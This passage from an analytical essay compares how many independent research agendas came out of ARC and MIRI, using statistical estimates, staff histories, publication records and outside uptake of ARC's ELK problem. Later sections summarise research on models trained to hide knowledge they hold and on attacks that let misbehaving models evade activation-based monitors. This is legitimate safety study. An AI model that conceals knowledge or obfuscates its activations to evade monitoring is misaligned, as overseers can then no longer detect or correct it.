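The starting figure of one researcher in 2013 is a guess, but it has little effect on the total, which depends much more on the last row. MIRI expected a research team of 20 in February 2020, and the five at the end are the theorists on its older staff page. The rate of decline in between is unknown. The total would be about 78 if the number had dropped to five at once, and about 144 if it had stayed at 20 until the team left. A total somewhere in the middle seems most likely, since MIRI cut back its alignment research but still spent at least $5.4 million in every year from 2019 to 2023.

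Kosoy and Armstrong were associates, so MIRI's total should include associates' time. If the number of associates fell steadily from seven in 2015 to two in 2024 and they worked half-time on average, they add about 20 researcher-years. Interns and three-week fellows would add only a little. MIRI's total is then about 130 researcher-years, compared with about 24 for ARC.

Let D be MIRI's number of descendants. The expected number at ARC is then

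E = (D / 130) × 24.

If descendants appear independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean E. The chance of seeing none is then exp(−E), and the chance of seeing at most one is (1 + E) × exp(−E). The second formula applies to the generous count, because a count that includes Demski's one-person programme should also include George Robinson's mentoring as a descendant.

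| Definition | D | E | Chance of none | Found at ARC | Chance of that few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 0.554 | 57% | 0 | 57% |
| Generous | 7 | 1.292 | 27% | 1 | 63% |

Even if ARC were just as good as MIRI at producing founders, it would more likely than not have produced as few as it has.

The result doesn't depend much on the guesses about headcount. The strict chance is 48% with MIRI's lowest staff total and 64% with its highest. It is 69% with the lower limit for ARC, 16 researcher-years, and 40% with the upper limit, 40 researcher-years. The Poisson formula also treats MIRI's rate as known, although the estimate rests on only three cases. A simple way to avoid this is to assume that the three descendants fell at random among the two groups' combined 154 researcher-years. Each would then have a 130/154 chance of landing at MIRI, and all three would land there 60% of the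 time.

A stronger objection is that many of MIRI's 20 researchers were not theorists. Much of its work at the time was in the programming language Haskell, and some of its recruits were software engineers. If MIRI had about eight theorists at the end of 2017 and five by mid-2024, its total is about 65 theorist-years, or 85 with the associates. On the strict count, ARC's expected number of descendants then rises to 0.85, with a 43% chance of none. On the generous count, ARC should have about two, with a 41% chance of at most one. ARC's record is therefore unremarkable even under the assumptions least favourable to it.

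Counting people gives a similar picture. MIRI hired at least ten theorists from 2015 to 2019: LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch, Garrabrant, Carey, Eisenstat, Herreshoff, Benson-Tilsen, Hubinger and Demski, whom MIRI had signed up by 2016. Only Eisenstat was still on its staff page in 2026. Of the nine who left, only Hubinger has a descendant agenda on the strict definition, while four do on the generous one: Hubinger, Critch, Garrabrant and Demski. Of the three people known to have left ARC, none has a descendant agenda on the strict definition and one does on the generous one. Even on the generous definition, the two groups' rates are not very different, and most of the people who left either group did not start an agenda.

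### Slow starts and forgotten failures

A year at ARC in 2026 has had less time to produce a founder than a year at MIRI in 2015, but all of these figures count the two equally. Kosoy took at least three years from becoming an associate to stating her agenda, and Garrabrant spent more than eight years at MIRI before he became independent.

If research takes at least three years to produce a descendant, about the shortest delay among the cases with known dates, then only work done before September 2023 counts. ARC had about 7 researcher-years by then and MIRI about 125. On the strict definition, E falls to 0.17 and the chance of no descendants rises to 85%. Even on the generous definition, that chance is 68%. A few people might produce a descendant sooner, so this adjustment probably goes too far, but the true values should lie between these figures and the unadjusted ones.

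The closure of MIRI's team also matters. Without Demski and Garrabrant, the generous count is five and ARC's expected number is 0.92, very close to its actual number, one.

Failed agendas tend to be forgotten, which could bias the comparison in the other direction. Leech wrote in 2023 that the live agendas had changed completely in five years. Some people from MIRI may have started programmes around 2017 that nobody now mentions, in which case MIRI's true rate would be higher than three in 130. Short-lived attempts by ARC's visitors could also have been forgotten, but MIRI's agendas are older and there has been more time to forget them. If half of MIRI's strict descendants are missing from the count, MIRI has six, ARC's expected number is 1.1, and the chance that ARC would have none is 33%.

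On the other hand, MIRI is the natural comparison partly because its alumni are known for starting things. A theory group picked at random might well have a lower rate, which would make ARC look better by comparison. Neither bias can be measured well, but they have opposite effects on the comparison, and neither seems large enough to make ARC's record surprising.

The remaining gap is therefore small. Without allowing for delay, ARC is about half a descendant short on the strict definition and about 0.3 short on the generous one. With the three-year delay, it is less than 0.2 short on the strict definition and slightly ahead on the generous one.

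None of this shows that ARC is as good as MIRI at producing founders. If something about ARC had made its rate half of MIRI's, the chance of no strict descendants would have been 76% instead of 57%, and nobody could tell the difference from a single case. Even if ARC were incapable of producing a founder, the chance would be 100%, less than twice the chance at MIRI's rate, so the absence of descendants is only weak evidence for that extreme view over equality with MIRI. At MIRI's rate, the chance of no descendants would fall to 5% after about 130 researcher-years, which ARC would take another 21 years to reach with five researchers.

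## Dependence on one lead researcher's judgement

ARC is too young for a count of founders to show much, so each proposed cause needs its own evidence. The first proposed cause is that the agenda depended on Paul Christiano's judgement. If one person chooses the problems and is the best judge of which failures are plausible, everyone else can still do useful work. A mathematician asked for an efficient way to estimate some quantity can find one and prove that it works without quite knowing why it matters. But after leaving, that mathematician has nobody to supply the next problem and little practice in deciding whether to abandon an approach or rescue it with a new assumption. They may do very well at a university or an AI company, but they are unlikely to start an agenda.

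Worst-case theory seems unusually vulnerable to this dependence, because it relies on many decisions that nobody can check. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, says that most of its theoretical work in his last six months assumed a detector that reliably recognises catastrophic actions. If the detector were as fast as the AI model it checks, developers could filter every action through it, and there would be no problem left to solve. ARC therefore assumed a detector too slow for that. It is hard to say whether the slower version keeps the difficult part of the problem, but somebody had to decide, and the work depended on that decision.

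### How much of the method is on paper

Mark Xu wrote a guide to this kind of research and said that most of the guide came out of long conversations with Christiano. He describes four activities: working out what should happen in realistic cases, turning that into requirements for toy cases, writing an algorithm that meets them, and looking for a case that breaks it. He would start to worry if he spent more than about three days on one activity without moving to another.

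One of his toy cases is a vault with two cameras, *x* and *y*. Let *d* mean that the diamond is there, and let *hx* and *hy* mean that someone has hacked camera *x* or camera *y*. Each camera shows a diamond if there is one or if someone has hacked it:

x = d or hx
y = d or hy

ARC wants a reporter that answers "*d*". One that answers "*x* and *y*" is bad because it reports a missing diamond as safe when someone has hacked both cameras. Xu then asks about a reporter that answers "*d* and not *hx* and not *hy*". It never reports a missing diamond as safe, but it gives a false alarm whenever someone hacks a camera and leaves the diamond alone. The formulas don't show whether this is acceptable. They are even less help if a single hack *h* fools both cameras. Both cameras then show "*d* or *h*", where *d* and *h* are interchangeable, so nothing in the formulas distinguishes a diamond from a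 hack. The theorist has to ask what feature of the real world the toy case has left out.

Xu offers many questions to ask at each stage, but he gives almost no examples from ARC's own work for the last two activities, because the examples would have needed too much context. Those two activities are central to the propose-and-refute loop. A reader could learn from the guide what ARC's theorists do, but would probably still need to work alongside one to learn how to do it well.

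### Fifteen months of trying to learn the agenda

Matolcsi did sit next to them, and his account is the main first-hand evidence for this explanation. Soon after he arrived, he noticed that nobody had written down many of the key questions ARC was working on, so people outside it, including potential applicants, knew little about its plans. He volunteered to write up the questions. ARC was very supportive, and he started drafting more than a year before he published anything.

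He repeatedly failed what he called a Turing test, which was to present the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who in his view "had the fullest vision of the overall agenda". He kept postponing the project until he understood them better, but he never reached that point. After leaving, he wrote his posts anyway, because his memories were fading and his understanding could only get worse. He apologised for the delay, which he thought was a big part of why ARC had explained so little in public. He warned that he had probably misrepresented some of what Christiano and Xu believed, and that one of them might have a solution he had failed to understand.

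He also compares ARC's project to a bridge across the Atlantic, built from both ends. The mathematicians and experimenters worked from Liverpool by studying small neural networks, while the conceptual researchers worked from New York by discussing how to use explanations that nobody yet knew how to write. If most of the staff were mathematicians and experimenters, most of them had little practice in deciding the direction of the research.

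All this is what one would expect if the agenda's direction depended on knowledge that was hard to pass on. But it is one person's account, written after he had left as a sceptic, and someone who thinks a plan is hopeless may struggle to present it as its supporters would. He also names Xu alongside Christiano. Xu had learned the agenda well enough to judge other people's versions of it, so Christiano's judgement could be passed on to at least one person.

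Matolcsi feared he had misunderstood the plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but a former colleague replied in 2025 that his posts described the big-picture plan, the common objections and ARC's usual answers well. ARC also announced the posts on its own blog. The colleague gave a different reason for doing the research, however. They thought the best case for it was the intermediate goal of a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works on neural networks, which would probably be useful for something even if the big plan failed. After more discussion, the colleague conceded one of Matolcsi's main objections and said that ARC should probably start work on it sooner. So at least two people other than Christiano and Xu had their own views about the direction.

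Christiano also replied, after returning to ARC in 2026. He wrote that in 2025 ARC had not really had a clear view on how an automatic search for explanations should divide its effort, which was one of the points that had troubled Matolcsi most. Matolcsi may therefore have struggled partly because there was no finished position to learn, a problem that better teaching would not have solved. But departing researchers are in much the same position whether the lead researcher can't explain the plan or is still working it out, because either way they can't take it with them.

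### Christiano's two years in government

If ARC could not set its direction without Christiano, it should have stalled or drifted when he left. By April 2024 he was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, housed at NIST, according to his NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024). He returned to ARC in the summer of 2026.

Christiano never left ARC completely. Grantable, a website that republishes data from US charities' tax filings, lists Jacob Hilton as working 40 hours a week as ARC's president in 2024, and Christiano as working a quarter of an hour a week as a board member. The other three ordinary board members have the same figure as Christiano, so it is probably a standard entry and not a measurement.

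Other evidence suggests that he did more. Gabriel Wu thanked him as a mentor in a thesis finished in March 2025. The colleague who answered Matolcsi that spring said Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve all the main objections, so people there knew what he thought and cared about it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) lists Christiano and Hilton as joint senior authors. Hilton's summary of the same results, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, describes them as joint work with Christiano and four others, and it dates from before Christiano's return. Christiano also advised people outside ARC. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which ARC funded, thanks him for getting the project started and for advice throughout,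 although much of that probably came before he joined the government.

His involvement was therefore somewhere between a board member's few minutes a week and a senior author's share of the work on a major paper. It may well have grown towards the end. His absence is evidence of what happens when the lead researcher stops running the group from day to day, but only weak evidence of what would happen without his ideas.

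ARC did well on that limited test. Eric Neyman wrote in *Competing with sampling* that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen since he came as an intern in 2022. The progress he described came while the two people Matolcsi had found so hard to satisfy were less involved. Christiano was in government for the whole year, and Xu had moved from the staff to the list of outside collaborators by August.

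Neyman had some reason to be upbeat, since the post also advertised jobs at ARC. He credited the progress to a more concrete goal and did not discuss Christiano's absence. Progress might have been faster with Christiano there. But the year's progress is hard to reconcile with a strong form of dependence, in which the staff can only solve problems that the lead researcher has chosen for them, because the change in 2025 was in the choice of problem.

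### Who wrote the plans

Christiano wrote or co-wrote the main statements of ARC's aims up to 2022. The last was *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, in which he, Neyman and Xu asked whether there is a general method for estimating quantities by deduction without a full proof. Hilton wrote the next broad account, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, in October 2024. He thanked Xu, Victor Lecomte, Neyman and two people outside ARC for comments, but not Christiano. Wu and colleagues list six authors for *Competing with sampling*, which is written from Neyman's point of view on ARC's site. Mike Winer wrote the most recent overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

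| Date | Statement of ARC's aims | Written by | Christiano's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *My research methodology* | Christiano | Head of ARC |
| 2021 | *Eliciting latent knowledge* | Christiano, Cotra, Xu | Head of ARC |
| 2022 | *Formalizing the presumption of independence* | Christiano, Neyman, Xu | Head of ARC |
| 2024 | *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* | Hilton | Government |
| 2025 | *Competing with sampling* | Neyman, Lecomte, Wilson Wu, Winer, Hilton, Robinson | Government |
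| 2026 | *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* | Winer | Government or newly back at ARC |

A researcher can sign a plan that someone else devised, so a list of authors is imperfect evidence of who did the thinking. There is better evidence in this case, because Wu and colleagues credit the conjecture behind the 2025 programme to Neyman and his five co-authors, who did not include Christiano. Christiano was a senior author of Wu and colleagues' paper, and it would be odd for him to sign that attribution if the idea had been his.

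The same paper shows how much the new programme drew on the old one. Its basic technique, which comes from an appendix to the 2022 paper, passes a summary of all possible inputs through a network one layer at a time, keeping track of averages, pairwise correlations and more complicated relationships. The plain version does badly, so Wu and colleagues made two changes. They gave special treatment to relationships in which the same neuron appears more than once, and in some versions they tracked one extra number that summarises the next level of relationships. When they removed both changes, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider. Hilton says in the blog post that ARC found these details only because it had set out to beat sampling. The group did more than solve an assigned subproblem, since it chose a new target and got an old idea of Christiano's to work, but it did not start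 a new field.

Some parts of the agenda seem to have suffered while Christiano was away. Mechanistic anomaly detection was for years one of ARC's main hopes for detecting deception. Winer writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either. The optimists among his colleagues had mostly put it aside. He says another part, dealing with real-world data, requires too much background to hand over to academics for now. These problems could reflect dependence on Christiano, or these could simply be the hardest parts of the agenda, which he couldn't have explained much better.

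ARC's main goal has become easier to understand. The physicist who spent two weeks at ARC in December 2025 had known about ELK for years but had trouble imagining experiments that would test it. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, he explains the matching sampling principle without apparent difficulty, comparing it to the way engineers calculate the chance that a bridge will collapse. He learned about it partly from Neyman's post. He also says that ARC is managed much like a university computer science lab, with projects, regular meetings about obstacles, and papers and talks at the end. Explaining a principle requires much less than leading research on it, but Matolcsi had still not felt ready to explain ARC's plans at all after more than a year.

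### Two studies of other research groups

Strong leaders are common in science, and many have produced plenty of independent researchers. In *The Chemist Breeders* (1972), the historian J. B. Morrell compared two early examples, Justus Liebig in Giessen and Thomas Thomson in Glasgow. Both ran teaching laboratories in the first half of the nineteenth century and wanted their students to do research. Liebig's students filled chemistry posts across Europe, while Thomson's school faded.

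Morrell thought that a forceful and well-known director helped a school. He also stressed advantages that Liebig had and Thomson largely lacked, such as a journal that would print students' work, better support from the authorities, and above all a quick, reliable technique in a new field. Liebig's technique measured the carbon in an organic substance. A student burned a weighed sample, passed the gas through glass bulbs that absorbed the carbon dioxide, and weighed the bulbs again. Carbon makes up 12/44 of the weight of carbon dioxide, so if burning half a gram of a sugar added 0.73 grams to the bulbs, the sugar contained 0.2 grams of carbon. An ordinary student could do this and know that the answer was good. Thomson's students mostly analysed minerals, a field whose leading authority, the Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius, had publicly attacked Thomson's results.

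With only two schools, Morrell could not separate these factors, and a university with a steady supply of students is not much like a nonprofit with five researchers. But the comparison suggests looking at ARC's technique as well as its leader. In the ELK period, a newcomer who thought of a counterexample needed someone experienced to confirm that it was plausible. The work on sampling has a tool closer to Liebig's bulbs. Wu and colleagues first run about 17 billion random inputs through a network to get a nearly exact average. They then scale the errors so that an estimate from *N* samples has an average squared error of exactly 1/*N*. A new method with an error of one in a million is therefore as accurate as a million samples, and anyone can check, without asking Christiano, whether it took less computation.

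A newcomer still has to learn what counts as "mechanistic", a word that ARC has never defined exactly. Winer illustrates it with the question of whether numbers below 2^30 more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 530 even and 470 odd. Sampling assumes that the rest are similar and estimates an imbalance of 60/1,000, or 6%. A mechanistic estimate makes no such assumption about the unchecked numbers, so it divides the surplus of 60 by all 2^30 numbers and gets about 0.000006%. Neyman says that ARC's researchers have strong enough opinions about what the word means for it to guide their work. Applying it still takes judgement, but several people now share that judgement and have tried to explain it in public.

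The other study, *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020), is much larger. It used academic family trees covering nearly 40,000 scientists who had published about 1.17 million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. To separate what a mentor teaches from the mentor's fame and resources, it compared people who trained with a prizewinner before the prize with similar people whose mentors had similar records but never won one. The first group were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their fields. They were also more likely to pioneer topics of their own.

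This counts against the idea that an exceptional mentor generally leaves trainees unable to think for themselves. The same study also found that the most successful protégés worked on topics unlike their mentors' and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. That is less encouraging for ARC, where almost everyone works on one agenda. All five full-time researchers ARC listed in September 2026, including Christiano, co-wrote the paper on random networks. Unlike a PhD student, who eventually has to find a separate topic to get a job, a researcher at ARC can share the group's topic indefinitely.

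The study can't show that shared topics hold protégés back, because the most able ones may be those who choose their own topics early. Even with careful matching, future prizewinners may have attracted better students. The study also measures success partly by prizes, which a group with no interest in academic careers might reasonably ignore. Still, it suggests that ARC's trainees would need work of their own, and that Christiano's presence is probably an advantage if they get it.

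### MIRI had a dominant thinker too

MIRI produced descendant agendas even though Eliezer Yudkowsky was at least as central to it as Christiano was to ARC, so a dominant founder is not enough to prevent them.

MIRI's researchers could tell whether they had solved a problem without Yudkowsky's approval. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues could prove that logical induction did what it was meant to do, and Sam Eisenstat could refute a conjecture on a public forum while working elsewhere. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lost confidence in agent foundations, Abram Demski disagreed and was able to carry on because he had a problem he understood and his own reasons for thinking it mattered.

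Christiano's ideas could also be used without him. People could read about his amplification proposal and adapt it to their own ends. Evan Hubinger, for example, planned to apply his work at MIRI to amplification, though he was never on ARC's staff.

It seems to matter whether researchers can judge their own progress, and this changed at ARC in 2025. Matolcsi left that January, before the group had settled on beating sampling, and wrote a critique. George Robinson stayed until at least August, helped write the new programme, and now wants to lead research on it in London. They are only two people, and Matolcsi might have become a sceptic under any agenda. But Robinson, who is trying to start a group, left with a problem whose solutions he could check himself, and Matolcsi did not.

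## What ARC published and who took it up

George Robinson can check his own results, but a research programme also needs money and colleagues, and ARC may have published too little for potential funders and collaborators to know what the work is about. People who never worked at ARC can extend only what it published. A junior theorist who did work there knows much more, but still has to persuade funders who lack that knowledge, usually with papers under their own name.

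If this explains much of ARC's record, outsiders should have taken up the problems ARC described well and ignored the rest. Theorists who had written papers before they left should also have come closer to starting an agenda than those who had not.

### Seven papers in five years

ARC's theorists released seven papers between December 2021 and December 2026, counting the ELK report. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* followed in November 2022. The third paper did not appear until September 2024 and dealt with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. Two more appeared the next month. One proposed consistency rules for heuristic estimates, such as the rule that new arguments should not shift an estimate in a predictable direction. The other compared ways to estimate the probability of language model outputs too rare to sample. Wu and colleagues published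 the sixth, on random networks, in May 2026.

The seventh, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026), came out with a counterexample to one of its own conjectures. Random sampling with *N* samples has a squared error of about 1/*N*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Hilton and colleagues had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does better by enough to keep the corresponding sum finite. They found such estimators for several problems, including estimating the share of possible answers that satisfy a random logic puzzle. Just before release, an internal OpenAI model found a case in which no such improvement is possible. ARC checked the counterexample in the proof-checking language Lean and posted the paper in roughly its original form.

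ARC's shorter posts include arguments about anomaly detection and some unfinished mathematics. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) call their post an interim technical update and say little about why the problem matters. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) gave other researchers a set of tiny neural networks to explain. ARC thought it more or less understood one with 32 parameters, but had failed to fully understand one with 432. The posts that state ARC's agenda are the overviews by Hilton and Mike Winer, the post that introduced the matching sampling principle, and Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), which leaves most of the case for ARC's approach to later posts.

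| Year | Papers | Agenda statements | Shorter research posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 and 2022 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 10 |

Each item counts once, so the ELK report appears only as a paper, although it also set out an agenda. The table leaves out hiring notices, contest results, posts that only announce a paper, and personal pieces such as Mark Xu's guide to research and David Matolcsi's critique. The only entry for 2023 is Christiano's Alignment Forum notice offering prizes for solving problems in matrix completion, which means filling in the missing values in a grid of numbers.

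ARC released no papers for about 22 months after November 2022, and none for about 19 months after October 2024. Most of Matolcsi's fifteen months at ARC fell in the first gap, and he co-authored none of the seven papers.

Only two of the papers clearly have a junior first author. Gabriel Wu, then an undergraduate, is listed before Jacob Hilton on the paper about rare outputs, and Wilson Wu is the first of six authors on the one about random networks. The first four papers list their authors alphabetically, as is normal in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so Christiano comes first on all of them. A funder from another field might take this to mean that he contributed the most. *'AI safety' tag*, the writer Gwern Branwen's list of papers on the subject, credits the one on consistency rules to "Christiano et al", without naming its other four authors.

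The December 2026 note names three people who had not been on an ARC paper before: James Brownlie, Yuqi Pan and Neekon Vafa. The positive results in their paper still hold, but its main conjecture is now very likely false and ARC has largely stopped pursuing the topic. The paper may therefore not help them much to raise money for a programme.

Among the people who left, those with more papers did not come closer to starting an agenda of their own. Xu was an author of the first four papers and has no known agenda. Gabriel Wu went to OpenAI. Robinson, who comes closest, has one paper, published only in May 2026. Matolcsi has none, but his scepticism better explains why he didn't continue ARC's work. These cases are too few to show that papers don't matter, but at least one funder in this field was willing to give Alex Altair a grant for the Dovetail fellowship when he had no results of his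 own to show.

### MIRI published more with similar resources

By the estimates used earlier, MIRI's first five years of mainly mathematical research, 2013 to 2017, took about 25 researcher-years, which is close to ARC's total so far. MIRI released more than twenty papers and technical reports in those five years.

ARC's and MIRI's output can be compared only roughly. Some of MIRI's reports were short, and ARC might have posted similar material on its blog or kept it as internal notes. People outside MIRI's staff also wrote or co-wrote some of MIRI's reports. The Longterm Wiki describes MIRI's full catalogue as a mixture of technical papers, reports and blog posts. But even if every ARC post counted as a paper, ARC would have only 21 items, about as many as MIRI's papers alone. MIRI also had its public forum.

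Vanessa Kosoy benefited from this openness. In 2016, as an outside associate, she published a long paper with Alex Appel on estimating the answers to mathematical questions with limited computing power, two years before she set out her own agenda. Evan Hubinger's case is less clear. MIRI was keeping most of its new research private when he joined in 2019, yet he went on to lead a team elsewhere. But he was already known for a public paper on learned optimisation, and one influential paper may help a founder more than many minor ones.

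### What the ELK prize bought

ARC was more public in January and February 2022, when it ran a contest for solutions to ELK soon after publishing the report. Under the contest rules, once ARC had posted a counterexample, every later entry had to answer it. Entrants therefore had to learn something of the propose-and-refute method to compete.

Holden Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) recommended the contest as a way into alignment theory. He argued that the field was new enough to require little prior knowledge, and that entrants had to make only one move in a back-and-forth game, with several examples to copy. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, explained the problem to general readers.

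According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and paid $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. The average full prize was therefore about $7,800.

At least two first-round winners kept working on related problems. Hilton shared a $5,000 prize and later joined ARC rather than starting an independent agenda. Sam Marks won $20,000 for one proposal. He and Max Tegmark later studied how language models represent true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), and Marks was still working on hidden knowledge in models in 2025.

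The contest lasted about six weeks, and ARC had no permanent forum like MIRI's where entrants could continue. The 2023 prizes were for much narrower mathematical problems. In 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* described the earlier prizes as either more educational in purpose or less central to ARC's agenda.

### Probing models for what they know

Other researchers turned ELK into experiments on language models. The best-known early example is *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues (2022). They took a yes-or-no question, attached each answer to it in turn, and recorded the model's internal activity both times. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, without telling it any correct answers. Let *p* be the probability that the probe gives to "yes" being right,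 and *q* the probability it gives to "no". The training minimises

(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second penalizes probabilities near 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

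ARC's theorists would have recognised the weakness from their work on the human simulator. A probe that reports what some person believes can be just as consistent as one that reports the truth. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this objection precise in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) by proving that probes for arbitrary yes-or-no features can do equally well on this loss. In their experiments, the probe often learned to tell apart irrelevant words added to the questions, or learned the opinion of a character called Alice when that was added. Rohin Shah, a co-author, had asked Christiano in 2021 how plausible a failure story has to be.

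Alex Mallen, Madeline Brumley and colleagues at EleutherAI stayed closer to ARC's set-up. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), they trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They could then train a probe on cases where the model answered truthfully and test it on cases where the model did not. The best probe closed 89% of the gap in performance between the truthful and untruthful cases, and 75% on questions harder than any it had trained on. ELK is mainly about those harder questions, since people can't label them reliably.

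By 2025 this line of work had moved further towards practical tests. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński, Emil Ryd and colleagues, including Marks, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model acted as if it knew the user was a woman but denied knowing this when asked. The most effective technique overall was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. This technique is useful for auditing present models, but nobody would expect it to work on every model that training might produce.

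### Anomalies and proofs

Researchers outside ARC also used mechanistic anomaly detection. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version on their quirky models. Given a randomly chosen untruthful answer and a randomly chosen truthful one, their detector rated the untruthful one as more anomalous about 95% of the time. At about the same time, Redwood Research used ARC's ideas in its work on measurement tampering.

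Later results were less encouraging. David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose tested many detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked on every model and task. Luke Bailey, Alex Serrano and colleagues attacked several kinds of internal monitor in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024). Their attacks could often cut the detection rate of probes for harmful behaviour from 100% to zero while the model still misbehaved 90% of the time.

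ARC had little more theory to offer these researchers. Winer wrote for ARC in June 2026 that nobody had turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The outside experiments therefore tested particular detectors, and it is hard to say what their failures imply about ARC's original idea.

In their 2024 paper on compact proofs, which ARC funded, Jason Gross and his colleagues asked whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about it. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list and devised 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a lower limit on the models' accuracy.

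The most obvious strategy is to check every input. If the list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. A computer can check them all, but a large language model has far too many possible inputs for this. A shorter proof has to use some fact about how the network works, such as that it attends more to larger numbers. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that more accurate explanations gave tighter limits.

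They struggled mainly with many small errors that had no obvious pattern. A proof has to allow for all of these errors pushing in the same direction, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. This problem is also the best argument for ARC's heuristic explanations, which can assume that such errors are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

Gross later co-founded Theorem, a company that uses AI to help prove that software is correct. Its work continues the interest in proof, but it deals with software verification in general rather than explanations of neural networks.

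### A contest that strangers could enter

In 2026 ARC found a problem that it could hand over more completely, because people can work on it without understanding why ARC cares about the answer. Contestants in its White-Box Estimation Challenge receive the weights of a random neural network and have to estimate the network's average output with limited computation. The contest host, AIcrowd, provides a starter kit, test networks and a public leaderboard.

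In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, which ARC hopes to beat. The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like ARC's more competitive, as AIcrowd explained in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. This was reasonable for a contest meant to improve those methods, but it makes success in the second phase weak evidence that they are better in general.

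In September, a contestant called 504aldo described their work in unusual detail in *Everything we tried*. They reported ranking tenth of 139 on the leaderboard, with a score about 70 times better than that of an example in the starter kit. They began with the method from ARC's May paper, which would have used 3.7 times the permitted computation on these networks. They rearranged its calculations so that the same work needed less. They had left out a computationally heavy part of the method, but then found that they could approximate it with one number per layer, which halved the error. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote all the code, while the contestant chose the directions and ran the experiments. The post also lists 25 ideas that didn't help.

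Other contestants soon used the published code, and one joked that 13 exact copies had appeared under other people's names. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) had already catalogued the methods in the Phase 1 write-ups. An August update added fourteen write-ups published since then, more than the number of short research posts ARC had produced in five years. Phase 2 closed on 17 October with $100,000 in prizes, in addition to $50,000 for Phase 1.

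This is strong evidence that people will extend ARC's work if ARC gives them a clear problem and a way to check their answers. Winer thinks academics could do the same with other kinds of computation, with one working on transformers and another on Turing machines. But ARC chose the target, and contestants only had to improve on it. Someone could do very well without ever practising how to choose a problem, which a new agenda requires.

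AI may also make this sort of problem less useful as training. The conjecture that failed in December had taken ARC's researchers and visitors about a person-year of work. Hilton and colleagues now think it was a mistake to put so much work into a formal problem that AI systems were likely to solve soon. Since then ARC has been putting more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. If it continues, it will write down more of the reasoning that Matolcsi had such trouble finding on paper.

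### Do these borrowers count as descendants?

Most of the outside researchers worked on ARC's problems without adopting its worst-case standard. Burns, Mallen, Johnston and their colleagues measured how well methods worked on particular models. A probe that closes 75% of a gap on hard questions is a respectable experimental result, but a single plausible failure would be enough to reject it under ARC's standard. This may be one reason the problems spread more easily than the method, since a student can publish a partial improvement, while a worst-case theorist who has found a counterexample to every proposal has much less to show for the time.

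Farquhar's and Bailey's teams kept more of the method, since both looked for ways to break other people's proposals. But neither tried to find an algorithm that would work no matter how learning turns out, so they adopted only the refuting half of ARC's loop.

These people do not count as descendants because they did not train at ARC. Leaving the standard behind does not exclude them, since a descendant has to keep only ARC's problem or its method. Gross is the hardest case because he led the work outside ARC with its funding and Christiano's advice. The definition used here requires doing research in the group under someone else's direction, and a grant and some advice do not meet it. A reader who disagrees could count compact proofs as a descendant agenda, at least until Gross turned to software.

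Dropping the training requirement altogether would also add EleutherAI's work on ELK and anomaly detection to ARC's descendants. But it would add to MIRI's descendants too, including John Wentworth and perhaps others who learned from MIRI's publications without working there.

ARC's limited publishing explains the lack of outside work on heuristic explanations better than it explains the lack of founders among its own staff. The ELK report gave outsiders a problem they could understand, and many worked on it, but for most of 2023 to 2025 they had little comparable to read about ARC's newer ideas. Xu and Gabriel Wu had both the inside knowledge and the papers, but neither is known to have started a research programme.

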